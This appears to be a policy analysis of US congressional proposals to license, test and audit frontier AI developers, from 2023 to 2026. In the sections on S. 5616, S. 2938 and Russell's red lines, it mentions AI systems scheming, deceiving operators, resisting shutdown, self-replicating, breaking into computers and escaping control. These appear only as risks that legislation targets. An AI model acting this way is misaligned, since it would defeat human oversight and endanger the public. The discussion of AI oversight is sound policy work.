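Developers of *open models*, which anyone can download and change, object that a licence assumes somebody stays in control of the model, while they give up that control on release. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing would not contain powerful models for long, because training keeps getting cheaper, and that it would leave society dependent on a few models with the same flaws. Supporters can answer that a delay of a year or two is worth having if people use it to prepare. Their answer to the concern about dependence is weaker, unless they also adopt Bengio's quota of licences for organisations that serve the public.

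Another objection is that delaying American developers would help China. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The strength of this objection depends heavily on the length of the delay. A three-month review would delay a company by three months at most, and the company could train its next model in the meantime. The objection is stronger against an indefinite pause, and Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose one unless other countries agree to it too.

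Much of the disagreement is about how likely a disaster is, which nobody can estimate very well. Suppose licensing costs the economy $10 billion a year, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. Licensing then pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by one percentage point. It will never seem worth the price to people who think the chance is already far below 1 per cent, but those who think it is 5 per cent will find it cheap.

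### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September 2023, six weeks after the hearing with Russell and Bengio. The one-page text that Senator Blumenthal's office published has five parts: a licensing system run by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, limits on transferring AI to adversaries, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

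The licensing provisions would require companies to register with the oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting accidents. The body could audit applicants, and the senators suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. The senators also wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, and were evidently aware of the warnings about regulatory capture.

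This is a licence for the developer, which is close to what Russell had asked for. But the page leaves out most of the details needed to make it work. It defines sophistication only by the example of GPT-4, and it doesn't specify whether a company needs the licence before it starts training or only before release. The condition for the licence is that the company has a testing programme, so it is unclear what happens if the programme is excellent and the tests show that the company's model is dangerous.

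Several smaller items in the framework also resemble the professors' requests. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine, as Russell had asked, and independent researchers would get access to data, as Marcus had asked. The framework also requires "safety brakes", which the senators defined as telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review, not as a kill switch like Russell's, which the phrase might suggest.

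Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the framework "a strong and positive step", and the Center for AI Policy urged Congress to pass it. People who worry about large companies capturing their regulators might not find Smith's approval reassuring, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and could have met the framework's conditions more easily than almost any other company.

Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. No such proposal appeared that year. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as an unfinished proposal in September 2024. Neither senator had introduced a licensing bill when that Congress ended in January 2025. Their next joint bill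 on frontier models, S. 2938 of September 2025, would have the Energy Department test the largest models.

It isn't clear why the senators dropped the licence. Part of the reason is probably that the framework left out details that a drafter would have had to settle, and each decision would have created opponents. They also sat on the Judiciary Committee, while a bill to create a technology regulator would most likely have gone to Commerce.

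### The Romney group's framework and bill

In April 2024 Romney, a Republican from Utah, and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that dealt only with extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. It proposed requiring developers of frontier models to get a licence before each release, on terms that depended on the model's risk. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, and a riskier one only for use by vetted customers. The senators left open whether an existing department, a new agency or a committee of several agencies should grant the licences.

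Eight months later, with Senator Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor, they turned this into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, under a Senate-confirmed official. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, compares the bill's reviews to those of CFIUS, the government committee that can block foreign takeovers of American companies on security grounds. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The sponsors said no such model existed yet.

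AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) reproduces the whole text, and the procedure runs like this:

1. The office designs an evaluation, which the sponsors call a "take-home test", and a standard way of marking it.
2. A developer that wants to release a covered model runs the evaluation itself, sends in the results and gives written notice.
3. The office may then open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
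4. If it finds that the developer has not done enough about the weapons and cyber risks, it may prohibit release, and it must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each of these also has a limit of 90 days.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison. Other violations would bring fines of up to $1 million a day. Owners of very large data centres would have to report the centres' locations, and companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power would have to check the identity of foreign customers.

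S. 5616 drops the word "licence" and most of what it meant. It provides the "presumption of approval" that Hassan's office promised. The review office *may* review a model, but if it does nothing, the developer can go ahead. The text doesn't say that a developer must wait for a review to finish, although the Secretary could set deadlines by regulation. A drug company, by contrast, can't sell its drug if it hears nothing from the FDA.

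The bill specifies what officials should measure better than the professors did. It sets a *baseline risk*, a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without the model, and the evaluation looks for outputs that raise the risk above that level. An experiment can test for such an increase, but it can't test whether a system is simply "safe."

The experiment would still be hard to run. Suppose that 1 per cent of biology students could complete a dangerous laboratory step unaided and 3 per cent could with the model's help, so that the model triples the danger. A trial would need about 770 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few developers would run a trial that large for every release, so they would probably rely on written questions and expert opinion, which are cheaper but less convincing.

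The bill bars the office from requiring the evaluation to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A system that deceived its operators or resisted shutdown would pass unless that behaviour counted as a cyber risk. Bengio wanted licences mainly because he feared AI acting on its own goals, which the bill barely addresses.

The bill does not exempt open models. "Deploy" includes releasing an open-source model, and a "developer" includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it a little further for some purpose). Under a literal reading, a university group that fine-tuned a very large downloadable model would have to run the federal evaluation before publishing the result. This is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' statement, in the text of the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024),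 that new rules should not keep out new entrants. The bill better addresses the objection about China, at least in the US market, because it covers any model accessible to users in the United States, wherever the developer is.

Congress would have authorised $50 million for all this. By Russell's estimate, investors put more than that into AGI start-ups every four hours, on average, in 2023.

The bill's findings cite a hearing on AI and national security that a Homeland Security subcommittee held in September 2023. They mention "academia" in passing, but not the Judiciary hearings at which Russell, Bengio and Marcus spoke. The findings therefore offer little evidence that the professors influenced the bill, and its subject also suggests that it came from elsewhere.

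Safety groups liked the bill. The Center for AI Policy called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI (*CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*). Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as the first detailed legislation to deal only with the extreme risks of frontier models (*Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*).

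The bill had no chance of passing. The senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before that Congress ended, and Romney was about to retire. It went to the Commerce Committee, which took no action on it. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists only its introduction. Romney had said that he hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion" for the next Congress and the incoming Trump administration. That administration chose voluntary review instead. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

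### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that supports the bill, lists it as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 in its petition *Congress*.

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defines the term to include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The human performance criterion is very broad. Most people use "superintelligence" for something far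 beyond human ability, but a court might decide that a system that only matched people at a wide range of office work was illegal.

Less powerful systems would come under a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Development of any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more would stop at once and could resume only when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to file its plans before development and get final approval before public release, Roll Call reports.

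So the bill would require both a licence for the developer and an approval for each model, starting at the planning stage. This is the nearest Congress has come to Bengio's checks at every stage or to Marcus's FDA-style review. The bill is tougher than both in some respects. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

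The threshold is a tenth of Romney's. The pause would cover new models on the scale of GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than three years before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill.

Companies could not resume work until the department was "fully staffed", which would give them a strong reason to lobby for its budget, even though companies normally gain when a regulator is short of staff. A president or a Congress that wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty. Government departments are rarely fully staffed in any case, so when the pause ended would depend largely on who decided that this one was.

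Casar said that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", which recalls Russell's remark about the ten permits a restaurant needs, but the comparison is common enough that Casar could easily have thought of it himself. In their announcement, the sponsors relied on the recent accidents and on safety promises that, in their view, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken. They did not mention the 2023 hearings.

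Not everyone who worries about AI supported the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports endorsements from several employees of leading AI companies, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who said that the most likely outcome of the present course was an "existential catastrophe". Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. His group also wants an enforceable agreement with China, so he was evidently not objecting to strong rules in general.

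Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump had spent that week denouncing a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### How far licensing got

| Version of the idea | Where it got furthest | Sponsors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the developer | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | 3 |
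| Government veto over a model's release | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Romney and Moran (Republicans), Reed and Hassan (Democrats), King (independent) | 3 |
| New federal department for AI | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Sanders, Casar | 3 |

Licensing of developers scored 1 (a framework) from September 2023 until September 2026, when the Sanders-Casar charter raised it to 3. The charter and Romney's veto have equal scores but very different levels of support. Romney's veto had sponsors from both parties, who reached agreement by dropping the licence, covering only the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, and allowing a model to be sold unless officials objected. Sanders and Casar restored the licence but combined it with a ban and a pause that even a sympathetic safety group would not endorse. Nobody has yet introduced what Russell described in 2023, a licence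 for developers with no ban or pause.

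## Testing and outside audits in place of a licence

Under the professors' plans, a developer would test its model, outsiders would check the results, and officials could then refuse a licence. Congress has been much more willing to take up testing and outside checks than the power to refuse. The main bills since the Romney group's are S. 2938, from September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026. Both would require developers of the largest models to undergo tests or audits, but neither would require a model to pass before the public may use it.

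An official who only collects test results, and cannot refuse approval, can also start without a pass mark, which none of the 2023 witnesses could supply. Members of Congress who dislike regulation may find such a test easier to vote for because they can call it fact-finding.

Leading developers had begun to publish safety plans for handling dangerous capabilities, and a 2025 California law required the largest to do so. Bengio's documentation and Marcus's safety case would have contained much the same information, but officials or outside experts would have reviewed it before a system's release.

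A bill can in effect require a licence without using the word, if it lets officials refuse a company permission in advance and revoke permission they have granted.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 29 September 2025, with Blumenthal as his only cosponsor, two years after they published their licensing framework. The bill applies to anyone, whatever their size or income, who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for commercial use. The duties begin when the developer takes steps to start a training run. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. Altman had said in 2023 that such a threshold would need to be kept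 up to date, and this requirement would make that hard.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Its staff would run standardised, classified tests and use red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. They would also arrange independent assessments where feasible and give each developer a report on the risks found. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it is used to secret technical work.

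Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary needed for the programme. The bill's examples are the system's code, its training data, its weights (the numbers that training produces), the software that runs it, and details of its design. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, so a government store of them would be a very attractive target. The bill makes the tests classified but has no other rules for protecting this material.

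The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". This includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming" (deceiving the people who build or operate the system). It also includes significant erosion of healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test could measure. The definition of loss of control covers any system that acts contrary to its instructions, which every chatbot sometimes does. These definitions do little harm in a programme that gathers data, but they would matter a great deal if Congress later made them conditions for a licence.

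The bill bars anyone from deploying a covered system, including by releasing it for download, unless they are complying with the duties to take part in testing and hand over material. It sets no safety criteria that a system must meet before deployment, although Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as doing so. A developer that had cooperated could release a model the day after it did terribly in the tests. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish testing, so a cooperative developer could apparently release a model before anyone in government had examined it.

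A developer that refuses to cooperate would pay a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, and the bill sets no maximum. The fine would apply even if the developer never released the model, so a company could not avoid testing by keeping a dangerous system for its own use.

S. 2938 therefore makes testing compulsory but doesn't create a licence. The Secretary can penalize a company for not taking part but can't reject a model for being dangerous.

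A licence could still come later. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and then update it every year. The plan would have to use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures, and suggest any changes needed to run them, such as a new agency. It would also have to outline ways to monitor computing hardware. The two senators therefore left much of their 2023 framework for the Energy Department to study. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

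The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, praised this part of the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. It welcomed the requirement that the programme consider even nationalising AI development. Congress could still ignore the plan, as it ignores many of the reports it orders.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. The bill scores 3.

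### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft came out days after President Trump's order on voluntary reviews. Besides rules for frontier models, it covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

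Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as sponsors the same six members who had released the draft, three Republicans (Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam).

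The new bill kept the draft's main invention, the *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer controls its risks adequately. It dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, called the draft's best-thought-out provision. The commentary pointed out that under the new bill an employee could still report an incident to the government, but would have no protection against being fired for it. The omission weakens a bill built around audits, because auditors depend on what insiders tell them.

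The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The bill divides developers of these models into three tiers based on their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also fulfill the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
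|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The tiers are a reasonable answer to Marcus's warning that regulation might keep small companies out, since a start-up that trained one very large model would have to do little more than write reports. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to change the law.

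The safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework, must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, tests for them, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover decisions about using a model inside the company. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, but the developer would write the plan. Breaking it could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The commitments in the plan would be enforceable, unlike the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, but this gives companies a reason to promise as little as the regulations allow.

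### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The Act provides for two kinds of outside check. The yearly audit establishes whether a large developer has followed its own plan. The IVO judges whether the plan, and everything else a very large developer does to control risk, is good enough. A very large developer could therefore pass the audit by following its plan, but fail the IVO's check because the plan left out an important safeguard.

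The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence, whereas an IVO must apply to the Under Secretary for one. The IVO must submit its own plan, including the tests it would use, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

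Once licensed, the IVO would have a legal right of access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the developer couldn't have a bad report rewritten first. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the main report within 30 days of receiving it.

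The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks by the model, or its escape from human control. In May 2023, Marcus proposed nearly the same comparison as the condition for a licence, but such comparisons are too common in regulation to show that he influenced the bill.

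The standard is also looser than it sounds. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. On a simple calculation of expected costs, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of disaster is below 5 per cent. An IVO might weigh deaths more heavily than dollars, but the bill gives no method for comparing them.

If the IVO finds that a model falls short, the developer must respond but generally doesn't have to agree, and it can keep selling the model while it disputes the finding. Referral to the Secretary of Commerce is compulsory only if the danger is both catastrophic and imminent. The Secretary may then issue an emergency order.

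The Act's closest equivalent to a developer licence is a registration rule. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The Act provides no ground for rejecting a statement that is complete and truthful. Operating without a current statement carries a penalty of $10,000 a day.

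The FRONTIER Act does contain a true licence, but it applies to the auditor (the IVO) rather than the developer. Officials can refuse or revoke the licence if an IVO doesn't meet its conditions, and the IVO then has to close. A developer that can't satisfy its IVO may continue operating.

### One company under both bills

Suppose a company has earned $2 billion a year for the past three years and spent $4 billion a year on AI development. Its 36-month totals of $6 billion and $12 billion put it in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. It has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and is preparing to release it. Suppose also that all the deadlines for starting the two schemes have passed.

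| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Why the company is covered | The training compute alone | The training compute, with revenue and spending deciding the tier |
| Before or during development | Join the Energy Department's programme | File a disclosure statement, pay the fee and publish a safety plan |
| Material to hand over | Code, data, weights and other details, to the government on request | Whatever the auditor and the IVO reasonably need, under security rules |
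| Before release | Be complying with the programme | Publish a report on the model, at the latest on the day of release |
| Regular checks | Government tests, with no fixed interval | An audit every year and an IVO report at least every six months |
| Use inside the company | Covered by the testing programme | Send the government a risk summary, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | No separate duty to report | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
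| If the results are bad | Receive a report with recommendations | Answer the IVO's recommendations in writing |
| Main fine | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for each violation |

Neither bill sets a point at which the company gets permission to release the model. The government would learn far more about the model itself under S. 2938, and more about how the company is run under the FRONTIER Act, though mostly second-hand. The Sanders-Casar bill would have made the same company stop development until a new department was ready to approve its plans.

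The tiers would miss some companies that ought to worry legislators. If a company spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million because it was saving its best models for its own research, it would fall into the bottom tier and need no safety plan, auditor or IVO. S. 2938 would still cover it in full. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which helps when a rich parent owns the laboratory. But its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns the laboratory directly. The omission is probably a drafting mistake.

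### Proposals still without a bill text

The strongest proposal since the summer of 2026 has come from Senate leaders, who haven't published any text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report of 11 September on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge a block in federal court.

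Power to block releases would turn a testing programme into an approval system. It would revive the Romney group's veto, though it still wouldn't license developers. How closely the system resembled Marcus's FDA would depend on whether models were approved by default when officials didn't respond, as in the Romney bill. An overworked agency would let most models through under that rule, but hold them all up without it. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any deal must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

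These three have a better chance of getting a bill passed than any earlier sponsors. Thune decides which bills reach the Senate floor, and S. 2938 has been in Cruz's committee since Hawley introduced it. But Cruz cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, and in September he said only that the committee might hold one. The talks don't yet count on the scale because no outline has been published.

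In the House, Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act marked up in September, with new wording on containing models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. LegiScan listed the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. The bill has six sponsors and scores 3, the same score as S. 2938, which has two sponsors.

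On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a rival bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, greater transparency, civil penalties and a power to stop dangerous models in an emergency. It doesn't mention a licence. Maloy said that companies should show they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check it.

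The SAFE AI Act scores 1. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in letting states adopt stronger rules. That matters to critics such as Bullock, who in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the Great American AI Act draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far but thought its limits on state law made it harmful overall. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text. With so little of the present Congress left, all these sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

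### Audits without standards

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules their profession has developed over generations. AI auditors have very few such rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. People also disagree about which risks matter most and how they would arise.

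The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a sharper version of this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It argues that the blueprint's audits and risk evaluations depend on methods that don't exist yet, so companies couldn't meaningfully comply with what look like duties until somebody developed those methods. The criticism also applies to much of the FRONTIER Act.

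Supporters of IVOs agree that the tests don't exist, but see this as a reason to have private verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes this argument. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. A legal right of access and a guaranteed market would attract money and talented people. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes that the Act doesn't fix one testing method in law and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice.

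This is a good argument for letting the methods develop, but it leaves open how to license the first verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to find that an applicant's methods are adequate to ensure acceptable risk, and nobody could answer a similar question about models in 2023. Judging five applicants would be easier than judging fifty models, and the applicants would at least have to defend their methods to experts. Still, the first licences would probably depend more on staff qualifications and sensible procedures than on proof that the tests work.

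The rules for revoking a licence could also distort the results. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have been inadequately controlled, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. A cautious IVO would therefore list every weakness it could think of, and officials would have trouble telling which ones were serious.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time. The Act requires companies to keep their audit reports and the material behind IVO assessments for years. It has no general requirement that developers record safety decisions as they make them, although regulations on safety plans might add one. Without such records, an auditor may have to rely on people's memories of why they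 released a model months earlier.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its auditor and its IVO. The developer and its yearly auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The section on IVOs doesn't ban payment by results and leaves conflicts of interest to regulation. Even with such a ban, an auditor knows that an unhappy developer may hire someone else the next year.

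IVOs would have unusually few clients. If six companies were in the top tier and shared three IVOs equally, losing one client would cost an IVO half its income. IVOs would also have to be independent of the AI industry while earning most of their money from it. Competition between verifiers, which Fathom sees as a strength, would make this worse if they competed by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could choose the agency that gave their mortgage securities the best rating.

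There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this for some plants in an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report that a plant over the pollution limit was within it, and the plants then polluted less.

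The FRONTIER Act as introduced includes something like the repeat measurements, because the Under Secretary may order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings. It doesn't include random assignment or a central fund, though adding them would be simple, since the Act already charges large developers a registration fee. These measures would help less than they did in Gujarat, because a second team can measure the same chimney much more easily than it can repeat a judgement about catastrophic risk. For the IVO to be independent in practice, Trahan's updated bill will have to specify who chooses it and who pays it.

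Lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs honest. The Act protects a licensed IVO from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, no sensible firm would take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt it. But the protection is so broad that a merely careless IVO would risk only the loss of its licence.

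### Agencies without staff

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules on safety plans, on licensing IVOs and on which model changes require a new report. The office would also have to examine the applicants, review every developer's incident reports and settle disputes about what companies may black out. The Act doesn't authorise any money for this work, and the developers' fees cover only the cost of the register. S. 2938 doesn't authorise any money either, although it would have the Energy Department testing the world's most advanced models three months after enactment. The bill from Romney's group included $50 million.

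Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take clients. If the office took all 180 days to write its rules and licensed an IVO immediately afterwards, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment. An administration that disliked the law could keep its most demanding part from ever taking effect by not licensing any IVOs.

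Private verifiers are partly meant to substitute for government staff. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, a supporter from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, said that federal third-party evaluation looked like a very good way to build capacity quickly. A private firm can hire engineers faster than a government department and pay them more. But the government still needs people who can recognise a bad verifier, and they have to be nearly as skilled as the verifier's own staff.

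Congress has made some progress on capacity. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. CAISI could give the Under Secretary some of the expertise the job would need. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, and Congress would still have to provide the authorised money in a later appropriations bill.

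## Prohibitions on self-replication and on breaking into computers

Russell wanted the law to forbid AI systems from copying themselves or breaking into other people's computers. Bills have since addressed both behaviours, but mostly as things to measure, report or reduce. A developer could complete the tests in S. 2938, or the audits the FRONTIER Act requires, and still own a model that breaks into computers.

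### Red lines, thresholds and duties to mitigate

A *red line* forbids a behaviour whatever its benefits. A *risk threshold* is a level of danger or damage that triggers a duty. A *duty to mitigate* requires a developer to take adequate steps against a risk. A developer that takes those steps has complied even if an accident still happens.

Suppose a model copies itself onto a server that its developer doesn't control, and somebody deletes the copy before it does any damage. The copying would violate a ban on self-replication, but a law that applies only above 50 deaths wouldn't cover it. Under a duty to mitigate, investigators would examine the developer's precautions and might find no fault with them.

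The FRONTIER Act's standard, like most safety regulation, allows more risk where there is more benefit. But the developer usually estimates the benefits, and it has every reason to overstate them. Red lines look crude because they ignore benefits, but this also means nobody has to estimate them. They also forbid the rare good case, such as a system that copies itself without permission to save a hospital's records. They therefore make most sense for behaviours that are hardly ever useful and easy to recognise.

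### Russell's argument

Developers would have to prove their systems safe, as aircraft and drug makers do. In *Written Testimony*, Russell dismissed the worry that some couldn't: "If that's not possible, so be it." The companies' promises to the White House that July listed a model's capacity to replicate itself among the dangers, but Russell complained that the companies had committed only to "give significant attention" to these dangers.

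Russell returned to the subject in December 2023, at a Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement*, Russell (2023) asked for proof, before a system's release, that it would not cross certain "red lines". His examples were self-replication, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information relevant to national security, and defaming real people. He did not list help with biological weapons, which he had called unacceptable in July, although the statement also discusses that danger. He proposed that any system that crossed a line be terminated and removed from the market.

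Developers can't supply such proof for today's language models. Russell described these models as black boxes that may have absorbed human goals from the writing they imitate. Training methods that discourage bad answers make such answers rarer but don't eliminate them. He compared those methods to a nuclear power plant that leaks continuously and explodes frequently. He saw no obvious remedy except abandoning language models in their present form as a route to general-purpose AI, which he thought unlikely while billions of dollars a month were going into them.

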